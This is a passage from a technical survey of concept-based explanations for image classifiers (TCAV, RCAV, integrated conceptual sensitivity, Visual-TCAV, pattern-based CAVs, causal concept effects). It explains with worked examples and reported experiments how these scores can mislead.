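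In the output of Captum's zebra tutorial, the mean varies considerably while the score hardly changes. Each row compares the same striped photographs with two different sets of 120 random photographs.

| Layer of GoogLeNet | Score, first random set | Mean, first random set | Score, second random set | Mean, second random set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inception4c | 1.00 | 1.75 | 0.98 | 1.97 |
| inception4d | 1.00 | 2.20 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
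| inception4e | 1.00 | 1.98 | 0.98 | 1.17 |

At inception4d, changing the random photographs halved the mean while the score remained at 1.00. At inception4c, the score fell slightly and the mean rose.

Some of this variation may be unrelated to the network's response to stripes. Captum's TCAV code uses the classifier's weights without scaling them to length one, so a classifier with weights twice as large gives means twice as large. The length of the weights depends on the training settings as well as the photographs. Before comparing magnitudes from different runs, analysts should divide each CAV by its length, or use the unscaled difference of means throughout.

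The smooth score of Schnoor and colleagues also accounts for the size of each sensitivity, but only relative to its uncertainty. None of these measures helps with saturation, because they are all based on the slope at the activation's current position.

### Taking a real step

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, replace the slope with a step of a fixed length. Their method, Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV), shifts the activation $a$ by a distance $\alpha$ along the CAV, runs the rest of the network and records the change in the class's probability:

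$$s_k(x) = p_k(a + \alpha v) - p_k(a)$$

Comparing the probability before and after the step accounts for competition between classes and allows for a nonlinear response between the two points. The result for a single image is a change in probability, so a value of 0.02 means that the step would raise the probability by two percentage points.

To test RCAV, Pfau and colleagues trained a network to detect cancer in images of lymph nodes. They had increased the contrast of the cancerous tissue so that the network could use contrast as a shortcut. They then changed the contrast of test images by 3% and recorded how much each prediction moved. For every pair of images, they checked whether each method identified the one whose prediction moved more. RCAV was right for 92% of the pairs and the sensitivities used in TCAV for 45%, while guessing would be right for half.

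In a second test, the researchers covered pictures of clothes with textures, such as spirals on T-shirts, and blended one texture into another to see how the predictions changed. RCAV was right for 64% of the pairs and TCAV for 53%.

Pfau and colleagues conclude that a linear approximation fails even for small changes. Results in their appendix suggest a different explanation. The main comparison for contrast comes from an early layer, where TCAV did worst. At three deeper layers, TCAV was right for 68% to 70% of the pairs and RCAV for 83% to 91%. Pfau and colleagues also repeated the RCAV test at the early layer with steps of different lengths.

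| Step length $\alpha$ | Average change in probability | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00002 | 81% |
| 1 | 0.0002 | 88% |
| 10 | 0.002 | 94% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 91% |

For steps up to a length of 10, the average change is proportional to step length, as a linear approximation predicts. The shortest step is practically a derivative, and it still orders 81% of the pairs correctly. Longer steps help, but most of the gap between 45% and 94% probably has another cause.

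One possible explanation is the use of probabilities. In a network with two classes, the same change in the logits moves the probability about 25 times as much at 50% as at 99%, so a measure based on logits would put many pairs in the wrong order. Another is that Pfau and colleagues may have computed TCAV's sensitivity in this test as a cosine similarity, which is how they describe it. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the gradient, so their version of TCAV would give the same sensitivity to an image with a steep response and one with a shallow response in the same direction.

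RCAV's score for a whole class is the fraction of examples with $s_k(x) \geq 0$, minus 0.5. Like the TCAV score, it counts only signs, so it can't show the size of an effect. It also counts exact zeros as positive, so the 100 saturated zebras, whose TCAV score was 0, would get RCAV's highest score of +0.5. A concept to which the network did not respond at all would get the same score. Averaging the changes in probability would show the effect size.

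Pfau and colleagues also checked for false positives by pairing concepts with classes that seemed unrelated, such as colours with aprons and textures with great white sharks. After correction for multiple tests, RCAV found no pair significant, while TCAV found every pair significant. Most of this improvement comes from the significance test. RCAV compares a concept's score with the scores of CAVs trained on shuffled labels, whereas TCAV uses a t-test. Before correction, the false positive rates for sharks were 93% for RCAV and 100% for TCAV with the t-test, and 13% and 60% with the shuffled labels.

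The new difficulty is choosing the step length. Pfau and colleagues recommend a length that changes the probabilities by between 0.001 and 0.1. This is practical for ranking images, but it sets the approximate size of the effect in advance, so an analyst can compare concepts at that length but cannot conclude from a change of 0.05 that a concept is important. A long step may also produce activations that no real image would, and the same length can represent very different amounts of a concept in different layers.

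### Stepping back from the concept

RCAV's forward step does not solve the saturation problem, because adding stripes to a clearly striped zebra still doesn't change the model's output. Measuring what the stripes contributed requires starting from a point without them. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input, does this if the baseline has no stripes.

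The simplest version, as in Captum's zebra tutorial, keeps TCAV's count of signs and replaces only the gradient. *Contrastive Pretraining for Visual Concept Explanations of Socioeconomic Outcomes* (2024) does this because plain gradients describe only the immediate surroundings of a point. For a saturated zebra, the average slope between $u = 0$ and $u = 3$ is 8/3, which is positive, so the score rises from 0 to 1. The score still does not depend on the size of the effect.

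Schrouff and colleagues go further with integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS). For an activation $a$ and a baseline $a'$, it is

$$\mathrm{ICS}(a, a') = \big((a - a') \cdot v\big) \int_0^1 \nabla p_k\big(a' + t(a - a')\big) \cdot v \; dt.$$

The first factor is the distance between the baseline and the activation, measured along the CAV. The integral is the average slope in the CAV's direction over the path between the two. The product estimates how much of the change in the class's probability comes from movement in the concept's direction. For a whole class, Schrouff and colleagues average ICS over the examples instead of counting signs.

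They tried several baselines, including the activations of black and white images. One of them, the concept-forgetting baseline, is $a' = a - \lambda v$, which moves the activation back by a distance $\lambda$ along the CAV. In that case, the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{ICS} = p_k(a) - p_k(a - \lambda v),$$

so ICS is RCAV's finite step taken backwards. For a zebra at $u = 3$ in the saturated network, the result depends heavily on the length of that step:

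| Distance back, $\lambda$ | New position, $u$ | ICS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.95 |

Schrouff and colleagues also suggest moving each activation back to the classifier's boundary between concept and reference examples. This avoids choosing $\lambda$ by hand, but it might not move the activation far enough to change the logit. If the boundary were at $u = 1.5$, the zebra logit would still be 8 and ICS would be 0.

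In one experiment, a network learned to distinguish vertical from horizontal bars, which were red or green at random. TCAV found colour significant at two of the three layers, although the network did not need it. ICS was close to zero for colour. For orientation, it was about +50% in images with vertical bars and −50% in images with horizontal ones.

In Schrouff and colleagues' results for photographs, the TCAV scores for "ball", "hoop", "floor" and "jersey" were all 1 for the class "basketball" at the last layer of an image network. Such ties are expected so close to the output. ICS, which takes size into account, ranked the ball first, followed by the hoop, and then the floor and the jersey. The TCAV scores for perceived race and gender were also high, at 0.91 and 0.85, but their ICS values were indistinguishable from those of CAVs trained on shuffled labels. Schrouff and colleagues rightly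 add that this result does not prove the network is unbiased.

At the low end of the scale, "zigzagged" had a TCAV score of 0.0002 for zebras and "dotted" had 0.1760. The ICS values for both textures overlapped with those for shuffled labels, so their effects may well have been negligible. The score for "zigzagged" is far from one half, but that distance doesn't show that zigzags count heavily against "zebra".

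A low ICS can also come from a poor CAV. When Schrouff and colleagues reduced the training examples for the bars from 30 per dimension of the layer to 0.1, the difference in score between networks that did and didn't use a concept fell from 45% to 15%. In wide layers with few concept photographs, values could drop below 0.1%. Adding copies of the photographs with changes such as different contrast helped in most layers.

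With a fixed baseline such as a black image, the sign of ICS does not show whether more of a concept would raise or lower the probability, so an analyst still needs the ordinary sensitivity. Reversing the CAV changes the sign of both factors in the formula, so "striped" and its exact opposite get the same ICS. Suppose that a photograph lies at −2 along the CAV compared with the baseline, and that the average slope is −0.1. ICS is +0.2 because the photograph has less of the concept than the baseline, which raised the probability, but more of the concept would lower it. At the last layer of a network with two classes, and with a baseline at which both are equally probable, the formula of Schrouff and colleagues gives every concept the same sign for a given photograph.

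Schrouff and colleagues also tested whether ICS helps people. They asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to guess whether a network would classify each of 40 images as a zebra. Their accuracy averaged 69% without explanations, 65% with average ICS values for the class, and 82% when they also saw values for each image. The values for single images clearly helped, but may have done so partly by revealing the prediction. ICS depends on the network's output for the image, and in one example that the network did not classify as a zebra, all the values were zero. A participant could have guessed the prediction from the zeros without learning which concepts the network uses.

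### Visual-TCAV

Visual-TCAV, a method by De Santis and colleagues, estimates how much a concept contributes to a prediction and shows where in the image the network detects the concept. It works on feature maps, the grids of numbers that a convolutional network produces at a layer.

De Santis and colleagues compute a CAV as a difference of means and average it over all positions, which leaves one weight per feature map. The weighted sum of an image's feature maps gives a concept map, with high values where the activations resemble the concept. They then use integrated gradients, starting from an activation of all zeros, to find how much each number in the feature maps contributed to the class's logit. They drop the negative contributions, rescale the rest, and add them up, giving more weight to feature maps and positions that match the concept.

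The result is between 0 and 1 and applies to a single image. In one example, a network mistook an ox for a dalmatian, and "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit's value. For a whole class, De Santis and colleagues average the results for about 200 images. If a concept appears in only some members of the class, such as pews in churches, they use only images that contain it, so the average does not depend on how common the concept is.

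Visual-TCAV was tested on small networks trained to recognise cucumbers, taxis and zebras. Some training images carried a coloured tag with the letter of the correct class, and the share of tagged images ranged from none to all, depending on the network. The test images had the wrong tags, so a network that relied on tags would make mistakes. As the share of tagged training images increased, accuracy fell, and Visual-TCAV's results broadly followed the networks' shift from relying on objects to relying on tags. TCAV scores, however, were high for both objects and tags in all the networks trained with tags.

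This is good evidence that size carries information missing from the score, but the test put TCAV at an unusual disadvantage. De Santis and colleagues computed their attributions at the last convolutional layer, with only a pooling layer between it and the classifier. If they also used this layer for TCAV, and if the classifier is a single linear step, each run's TCAV score could only be 0 or 1. The gradient at that layer would also be constant, so the test would not show how well Visual-TCAV handles saturation.

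Because Visual-TCAV drops negative contributions, it cannot distinguish a concept that counts against a class from one that the network ignores. For example, the network trained only on tagged images classified any image without a "C" or "T" tag as a zebra. Visual-TCAV correctly gave the "Z" tag almost no importance, but it could not show that the "C" and "T" tags counted against "zebra".

The rescaling also removes information about confidence. De Santis and colleagues divide each class's rise in logit above the baseline by the largest rise of any class, so the contributions to the class with the largest rise always add up to 1. A barely recognised zebra and an obvious one can therefore have the same value for stripes. The values for different concepts don't add up to a complete explanation, because concepts such as "car" and "wheel" overlap. De Santis and colleagues have tested the method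 only on convolutional networks. They warn that in vision transformers the activation at one position can contain information from elsewhere in the image, which would make the concept maps less reliable.

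## Does the score concern the concept it is named after?

Counting signs, averaging sensitivities and taking real steps all rely on a CAV that points towards the intended concept. The CAV is called "striped" because an analyst collected some photographs and gave them that label. If those photographs also differ from the comparison set in some other way, the CAV may point towards that difference instead. The score would then describe the model's sensitivity to that difference rather than to stripes.

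High classifier accuracy on new photographs suggests that the concept can be detected from the layer's activations. It doesn't show that the CAV is the direction in which the concept moves those activations. An analyst needs that direction to find out whether the output responds to the concept.

### A disturbance that affects both numbers

Suppose a layer produces two numbers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and a concept adds 1 to $a_1$ and leaves $a_2$ unchanged. Each photograph also has a disturbance, perhaps its exposure, that adds $u$ to both numbers. Reference examples then have activation $(u, u)$, and concept examples have $(u + 1, u)$. Let $u$ be normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 3.

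A classifier that used only $a_1$ would be right for about 57% of the photographs, because a high $a_1$ usually comes from a high disturbance $u$. Subtracting $a_2$ from $a_1$ removes the disturbance and leaves exactly 1 for concept examples and 0 for reference examples. The best classifier therefore has weights along (1, −1). Its weight on $a_2$ is negative because it uses $a_2$ to measure and subtract the disturbance, not because the concept lowers $a_2$.

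Now suppose that the logit is $a_1 + 2a_2$, so the gradient is (1, 2) everywhere.

| Direction | Accuracy as a classifier | Concept sensitivity | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1), from the best classifier | 100% | −0.71 | 0 |
| (1, 0), the way the concept moves activations | 57% | +1 | 1 |

Both scores are calculated correctly. A step along (1, −1) lowers the logit because it lowers $a_2$, which has a large weight. But adding the concept to a photograph moves its activation along (1, 0), which raises the logit. So (1, 0) gives the right answer about the concept even though it classifies hardly better than guessing, and the perfect classifier, (1, −1), gives the wrong one.

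New reference examples would not reveal the problem, because they would contain the same disturbance. Every run would score 0, and the significance test would indicate a clear negative influence.

Real activations also contain noise that affects each number separately. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between $a_1$ and $a_2$ within each set of examples. If the noise is normally distributed and has the same spread in both numbers and both sets, the best separating direction is $(1, -\rho)$. Its sensitivity, before scaling, is

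$$1 \times 1 + 2 \times (-\rho) = 1 - 2\rho.$$

The score is 1 if $\rho$ is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. For the same network and concept, an analyst whose photographs have similar exposure could report 1, while another whose photographs vary widely in exposure could report 0.

### Pattern-based CAVs

Pahde and colleagues prove that logistic regression and support vector machines both tend to turn away from the concept's direction when there is shared noise. Following earlier work on brain imaging, they call a classifier's weights a filter and recommend using a pattern instead. The difference is easiest to see with least squares. If $t_i$ is 1 for a concept example and 0 for a reference example, and $a_i$ is its activation, the two methods solve

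$$\min_{w,\,b} \sum_i \left(t_i - w \cdot a_i - b\right)^2 \quad \text{(filter)}, \qquad \min_{p,\,c} \sum_i \left\lVert a_i - t_i\, p - c \right\rVert^2 \quad \text{(pattern)}.$$

The filter $w$ predicts the label from the activations, so it gives weight to any activation that helps the prediction, including those that only measure the disturbance. The pattern $p$ predicts the activations from the label, so it describes how each activation changes, on average, when the concept is present. It is the difference between the mean activations of the two sets, which in the example is (1, 0) if there are enough photographs.

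According to *Concept activation vectors*, a recent variant called FastCAV has the same direction as this simple CAV and differs only in length, so it gives the same TCAV scores. FastCAV runs from the mean of all the examples to the mean of the concept examples. When the two sets of examples are the same size, ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) also approaches this direction as the penalty grows.

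A pattern-based CAV does not depend on the units of the activations either. Suppose an engineer halves $a_1$ and doubles the next layer's weight on it, which leaves every output of the network unchanged. The best classifier now has weights along (2, −1), and the gradient is (2, 2). Their dot product is 2 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 2, which is positive, so the classifier's score jumps from 0 to 1. The difference of means becomes (0.5, 0), and its sensitivity is still 0.5 × 2 = 1. Bringing the activations to a common scale before training the classifier reduces this problem, but Pahde and colleagues found that pattern-based CAVs still matched the concept's direction better.

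However, the pattern-based CAV varies more by chance. With 50 photographs in each set, the difference between their averages of $u$ has a standard deviation of 0.6 from chance alone. This difference enters both numbers of the CAV, and the large weight on $a_2$ magnifies its effect on the sensitivity. The pattern-based CAV would give a score of 0 about 29% of the time, and reducing this to 5% would take about 440 photographs in each set. The classifier converges on the wrong direction with only a few photographs.

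### How well do patterns work in real networks?

Pahde and colleagues tested the directions by editing images to see how a concept moves the activations. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened hand X-rays, and replaced the defining parts of artificial birds. The difference between the activations of the original and edited versions of an image gives the concept's true direction for that image.

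In the image network VGG16, pattern-based CAVs were closer to the true directions than CAVs from support vector machines at all 13 convolutional layers, for all three kinds of image. The support vector machines more accurately identified which images contained the concept. This is the same trade-off as in the two-number example. The test somewhat favours pattern-based CAVs, because a difference of means over such images will resemble the average of their true directions.

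A second experiment avoids this problem by measuring accuracy instead of angles. The networks had learned to use the timestamp or the brightness as a shortcut to one of the classes. Pahde and colleagues retrained them with a penalty on the square of the concept sensitivity, so that the logit would stop responding to steps along the CAV. If the CAV points the wrong way, the penalty suppresses the response to something other than the shortcut. They then added the timestamp or the brightness to every test image and measured the networks' accuracy.

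| Network | Shortcut | Accuracy before | After, support vector machine | After, pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | timestamp | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| VGG16 | brightness | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| ResNet18 | timestamp | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18 | brightness | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | timestamp | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | brightness | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

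Patterns did better in five of the six cases, and in one of them by a very wide margin. In ResNet18, the success with timestamps came with a drop in accuracy on ordinary skin photographs, from 0.84 to 0.76. Even so, this is the best evidence that the choice of CAV matters outside two-dimensional examples.

There is less evidence from TCAV scores themselves. In the bird experiment, only pattern CAVs gave scores at the maximum distance from one half in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0. Maps of the sensitivity at each position suggest a reason. For one class with a distinctive wing, the classifier's CAV gave many negative values unrelated to the wing, and together they outweighed the positive ones. The overall sensitivity was therefore negative, even though the network was using the wing as evidence for the class.

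In ResNet18, every method reached the maximum distance. Pahde and colleagues attribute this to sensitivities that spread evenly over all 49 grid positions. If they took the activations after the last block, the likelier reason is that only average pooling and one linear layer follow. The gradient would then be the same at each position, and every score would be 0 or 1, even for a random CAV, so the ResNet18 result would not be evidence for any of the methods.

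Pahde and colleagues still recommend classifiers for deciding whether a concept is present in an image.

### Examples that have something else in common

Taking the difference of means removes only disturbances that are equally common in both sets. Suppose the striped photographs in the two-number example are also darker, which lowers their $a_2$ by 0.6 on average. The difference of means is now (1, −0.6), its sensitivity before scaling is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and the score is 0 again. Adding more photographs from the same source would not correct this.

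In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how often CAVs rely on such accompanying features, using 148 kinds of object, such as horses, cars and buildings, in a ResNet-50. For each kind, they trained a classifier on 50 photographs with the object and 50 without it. They then trained a second classifier, using the first one's false positives as the concept examples. For horses, for example, these were 50 photographs without a horse that the first classifier had labelled as horses. Although its concept examples contained no horses, the second classifier recognised horses in new photographs almost as well as the first. Across all 148 objects, the average accuracy was 74% for the second kind of classifier and 81% for the first, compared with 50% for guessing.

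The average cosine similarity between the two CAVs for the same object was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", objects that often appear together. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary CAV consists of features that accompany the object. The similarity is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because they selected the false positives for being on the positive side of the first CAV. Another CAV trained on such photographs would resemble the first whatever the first represented. The accuracies are stronger evidence. An analyst who saw 74% accuracy on new photographs would have no reason to suspect that none of the concept examples contained the object.

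Accuracy on the training photographs is even weaker evidence. The layer has many more numbers than there were photographs, so the classifiers separated the training sets perfectly for all 148 objects.

### Red triangles

Nicolson and colleagues studied how this affects scores. They created a collection of artificial pictures called Elements, each with four objects that vary in colour, shape and texture, and trained a small network to recognise combinations such as striped triangles. In one version, all combinations were equally common, while in another, only triangles could be red.

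With the first version, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores at several layers for the class of striped triangles, as they should. With the second, "red" had high scores too. The examples for "red" came from the same restricted pictures, so every red object in them was a triangle, and the CAV for "red" could equally have been called "red triangle". Nicolson and colleagues call such CAVs entangled. When they also required every triangle to be red, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were almost as similar to each other as two CAVs for the same concept.

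They regard the high score for "red" as misleading because the network classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles correctly, and therefore probably did not use colour. But every red object in these pictures is a triangle, so a network that treated red as additional evidence for triangles would also make no mistakes. Pictures of red striped squares would show whether the network relies on colour, since a network that does would tend to call them triangles. Until someone runs that test, the high score could come from an entangled CAV, a network that uses colour, or both.

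A relative CAV that uses blue and green triangles as the comparison set largely removes the effect of shape. It represents red as opposed to blue and green, which is narrower than "red", but the ordinary CAV has a similar limitation. In the unrestricted pictures, the CAVs for different colours had negative cosine similarities, so a step towards red was also a step away from blue and green.

Nicolson and colleagues recommend checking whether the similarities between the CAVs of related concepts match what one would expect. In their ResNet-50, for example, the CAV for "sidewalk" was similar to those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". Many of the "hedge" photographs showed a hedge beside a path or road, so the CAV for "hedge" partly represented streets.

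### Stripes on the left

A CAV can also encode position in the image, because flattening a convolutional network's grid of activations preserves where each activation came from. If all the concept examples have stripes on the left, the CAV may represent stripes on the left.

To detect this, Nicolson and colleagues put the CAV back into the shape of the grid and compute the length of the part at each position:

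$$N_{ij} = \lVert v_{ij} \rVert$$

Here $v_{ij}$ contains the CAV's components at row $i$ and column $j$. The concept sensitivity sums the contributions from all positions, and a position where $N_{ij}$ is close to zero contributes almost nothing. With ordinary examples of stripes, the map averaged over 30 CAVs was even, although the maps for individual CAVs were patchy. When the stripes were on only one side of the pictures, or the middle or edges of photographs were greyed out, the maps followed the position of the stripes.

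The effect on scores appeared in a network with classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For this class, "stripes" and "stripes on the left" had high scores, while "stripes on the right" often scored no differently from random CAVs. An analyst whose photographs all had stripes on the right might have concluded that the network ignores stripes.

The same comparison is useful when the analyst makes it on purpose, because different scores for the left and right versions are evidence that the network treats stripes differently depending on their position. In a vision transformer, the left and right scores also differed, but much less. Nicolson and colleagues describe this result as preliminary.

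### The same name at different layers

CAVs for "car" at different layers may represent different things, even when they are trained on the same photographs. Nicolson and colleagues generated images that strongly match the "car" CAV at successive layers of a ResNet-50. The images showed box-like shapes at the earlier layers and recognisable parts of cars only at the later ones. E-TCAV and GCAV treat differences between layers as redundancy or noise, but here the scores may differ because they measure sensitivity to different things.

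Classifier accuracy does not help choose between the layers. In the same network, it was above 96% for stripes at every layer that Nicolson and colleagues tested. Scores near the end of the network suggested that stripes count in favour of "tiger" and "leopard", but scores at earlier layers gave no evidence that these classes respond to stripes. The researchers advise computing CAVs at several layers. The analyst can be more confident in the result if the scores agree. Reporting only one score when they disagree would hide that the answer depends on the layer.

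### How much depends on the collection of examples?

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) examined how the source of the examples affects a CAV. They took one network that recognises scenes, such as bedrooms and cornfields, and computed CAVs for 32 concepts from each of two public collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. They measured how well each CAV recognised its concept by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random photograph with the concept gets a higher value than one without it. The average AUC was 92% for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal, yet the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. The similarity for "rock" was slightly below zero.

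Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the cause is a difference in what the collections contain. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal's photographs but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. The researchers recommend using examples that resemble the network's training data. They also found that the concepts were often harder to recognise than the classes they were meant to explain. In one case, "toilet", "shower" and "bathtub" were all harder to recognise than "bathroom". A classifier for "bathtub" can then do well by recognising bathrooms, in which case its CAV will raise the bathroom logit for a reason that has little to do with bathtubs.

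Two CAVs can have low similarity and still get the same score. If the gradient is (1, 1), the CAVs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of zero and both score 1. Random variation also lowers the similarity between CAVs, so a fair comparison would include two CAVs trained on separate halves of the same collection. The 2022 result is a good reason to distrust the names of CAVs, but we can't infer from it how much the scores would change.

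Later work by Nicolson and colleagues looked more closely at the reference examples. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma and tested it for signs that doctors use, such as irregular blood vessels, with 70 concept photographs for each sign. With random skin photographs as the reference, the concept classifiers were only 50% to 65% accurate. With photographs that doctors had labelled as lacking the sign, accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%. For features unrelated to the disease, such as rulers and dark corners, accuracy was between 80% and 90%.

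The scores for the medical signs still looked convincing. With either set of reference examples, many were consistent across layers, and signs that doctors associate with melanoma had high scores for melanoma. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless conclude that none of these scores can be interpreted, because the CAVs don't seem to represent the signs. This seems right for the random reference examples, where some classifiers did no better than guessing. A medically plausible score from one of those classifiers' CAVs is not evidence that the network reasons like a doctor.

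For the other reference set, they argue that CAVs with opposite meanings were among the most similar. "Regular blood vessels" had a similarity of 0.11 with "irregular blood vessels" and zero or less with everything else. They suspect that the two CAVs were alike because they shared a reference set, which would be enough to explain the similarity. If an analyst compares two random sets with the same third set, all of equal size, the differences of means will have a similarity of about 0.5, since half of the random variation in each comes from the shared set. Some similarity is also to be expected because both CAVs lead from "no visible vessels" to "visible vessels". An analyst who wants to know about irregularity should compare irregular vessels with regular ones directly.

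Good accuracy did not guarantee a clear answer either. For rulers, the score suggested a positive influence on the melanoma prediction at one layer and a negative one at a later layer, although classifier accuracy at the two layers differed by less than one percentage point. For dark borders, the position maps showed that the CAV mostly represented borders at the top of the picture. Randomly flipping the concept photographs made the classifier more accurate and gave significant scores at more layers, but hardly changed the maps.

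### Scores supplied by someone else

A deliberate choice of examples can change a score, just as an unlucky one can. *Concept activation vectors* shows, using a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, that someone who controls the CAV can push the scores of chosen classes towards 0 or 1. The network stays the same, so testing its accuracy would not reveal the manipulation. The paper presents this as a worst case and reports no cases of it in practice.

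A milder version can happen without bad intentions. If a concept has nothing to do with the class, and each run at the chosen layer scores either 0 or 1 with equal probability, an analyst who tries four sets of reference examples has a 94% chance of getting at least one score of 1. If the set that scores 1 also has the most sensible-looking photographs, the analyst can easily find a reason to report only that set.

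This matters when a company reports a low score for "gender" or "race" as evidence that its network is fair. Passing the significance test is weak evidence that the score concerns the named concept, because all the runs may use the same selected photographs. High classifier accuracy is also weak evidence, since classifiers trained without a single example of the object still reached 74% on average. To check the score, an outsider needs the concept examples, the reference examples, the layer, the method for computing the CAV, and enough access to the network to compute gradients. The outsider can then look through the photographs for features that accompany the concept and repeat the calculation with independently chosen examples. An outsider given only the score can't tell which direction it describes.

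## Do TCAV scores agree with what a model is known to use?

To check whether a TCAV score is right, an analyst needs a network whose use of the concept is known independently of TCAV. Researchers have built such networks, usually by controlling the training data, but they have not agreed on what the score should match. Some measure how the output changes when they add the concept to an image or remove it, as Pfau and colleagues did with contrast. Others measure how much accuracy the network loses without the concept, or count how often the concept occurs in the class.

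### Three possible right answers

An invented network shows how far these targets can differ. Its zebra logit is $10s + 0.5g - 8d$, where $s$, $g$ and $d$ are 1 if a photograph shows stripes, grass or a saddle, and 0 if not. The only other class is "horse", whose logit is always 5. All the zebra photographs show stripes, 90% show grass and none show a saddle. Suppose that the chosen layer contains exactly $s$, $g$ and $d$, and that each CAV points in the direction of its concept.

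| Concept | Share of zebra photographs | Change in zebra logit from adding it | Accuracy lost by removing it | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stripes | 100% | +10 | 100 points | 1 |
| grass | 90% | +0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| saddle | 0% | −8 | 0 | 0 |

The score for "grass" almost exactly matches the frequency but is far from the loss of accuracy, because the network recognises every zebra without grass. The score for "saddle" matches both, but neither target measures the effect of adding a saddle, which would make the network classify every zebra as a horse. The scores give the correct direction for all three effects, which is all that the formula guarantees. A study that finds agreement with one target has therefore not shown agreement with the others.

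### The caption experiment

In 2018, Kim and colleagues tested TCAV against an approximately known answer. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption at the bottom of each, such as "cab" on a picture of a cab. A noise parameter $p$ was the probability that they replaced the correct caption with a random word, such as "rabbit".

Kim and colleagues trained four networks, each with a different value of $p$. Each network could learn to recognise the object, the caption or both, so they measured its accuracy on images without captions. Accuracy should stay high if the network had learned to recognise the objects and fall if it relied on captions. They computed a CAV for each object from the images of its class, and one for each caption from images in which they had shuffled all the pixels outside the caption.

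For cabs, accuracy on images without captions indicated that all four networks relied more on the object than on the caption, and the TCAV score for the object was high. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the object were higher in networks trained with a larger share of wrong captions. Kim and colleagues concluded that the TCAV score closely matches the ground truth.

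Most of the evidence comes from the cucumber results. Since the right answer for cabs was the same in all four networks, a method that always favoured objects would have passed that test. For cucumbers, the four scores had to rise with accuracy, which four scores in random order would do one time in 24. This is fair evidence that the score can be used to tell which of two networks relies more on an object.

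The experiment is much weaker evidence about the size of a score. As a network's response to an object grows, more of the sensitivities become positive, until nearly all of them are and the score can't rise. The score may therefore rise with the network's reliance on the object only up to a point. Four networks are too few to show where it levels off, and nothing in the experiment suggests that a score of 0.8 means twice the reliance of 0.4.

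The test also doesn't separately measure whether a network uses the captions. A network that can recognise a cab from either the object or the caption keeps its full accuracy when the captions are removed, just like a network that never used them. De Santis and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment with coloured tags, described above, because their test images carried the wrong tags. For the network trained without tags, the TCAV scores were high for objects and neutral or low for tags, as they should be. For the other networks, the scores were high for both, as one would expect if the score had reached its ceiling.

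Kim and colleagues also tested saliency maps on two of their caption networks. Fifty people recruited online looked at the maps and rated how important the image and the caption were to the network. They got the right answer only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This isn't a direct comparison with TCAV, because the participants never had to interpret TCAV scores.

### When two concepts occur together

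If photographs of bicycles often contain cars, a network's bicycle output will be higher on average for photographs with cars, even if the network ignores cars completely. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, propose a measure that separates the two cases. For a concept $C$ and a network with output $f(I)$ for image $I$, it is

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(I) \mid do(C = 1)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(I) \mid do(C = 0)\big].$$

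$\mathbb{E}$ is an average, and $do(C = 1)$ means making the concept present without changing anything else in the image. In practice, the researcher makes pairs of images that differ only in the concept and averages the difference in the model's output probability.

Goyal and colleagues trained a network to distinguish horizontal from vertical bars. In the training images, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The network nevertheless learned to ignore colour and made the same prediction when the researchers changed a bar's colour. Colour therefore had no causal effect on the prediction, but its TCAV score was 1.0.

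Goyal and colleagues suspect that the correlation between colour and orientation misled TCAV. To see how it could, suppose the network has discarded colour by the chosen layer, which contains a single number $a$, equal to 1 for vertical bars and −1 for horizontal ones. The logit for "vertical" is $5a$. An analyst who wants a CAV for "green" takes green bars as concept examples and red bars as reference examples, both from the training images. If those images contain equal numbers of vertical and horizontal bars, 90% of the green bars are vertical and 90% of the red bars are horizontal. Any sensible classifier will therefore learn that a positive $a$ means green, and will be right 90% of the time. The CAV then points towards "vertical" and every sensitivity is +5, so the score for "green" is 1, even though changing a bar's colour would change neither $a$ nor the logit.

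The problem is worse here because the network ignores colour, which leaves the classifier only orientation to use. Even a weak correlation between colour and orientation is enough to cause it. If 60% of the green bars are vertical and 60% of the red bars are horizontal, a difference of means from 50 examples of each colour will point towards "vertical" about 98% of the time. The analyst can avoid this by choosing equal numbers of vertical and horizontal bars in each colour. The classifier's accuracy would then drop to 50%, a clear sign that the layer contains no information about colour.

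### Scores beside measured effects

Goyal and colleagues also trained networks on data with different degrees of bias. Besides the bars, they used photographs of bathrooms and showers, some with an object pasted in, and portraits of women and men with or without blonde hair. They could not change the hair colour in the portraits exactly, so they estimated the effect with StarGAN, a network that edits images. The last column gives the difference in average output between unedited images with and without the concept.

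| Concept | Share of each class with the concept | Causal effect | TCAV score | Plain difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red bar | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
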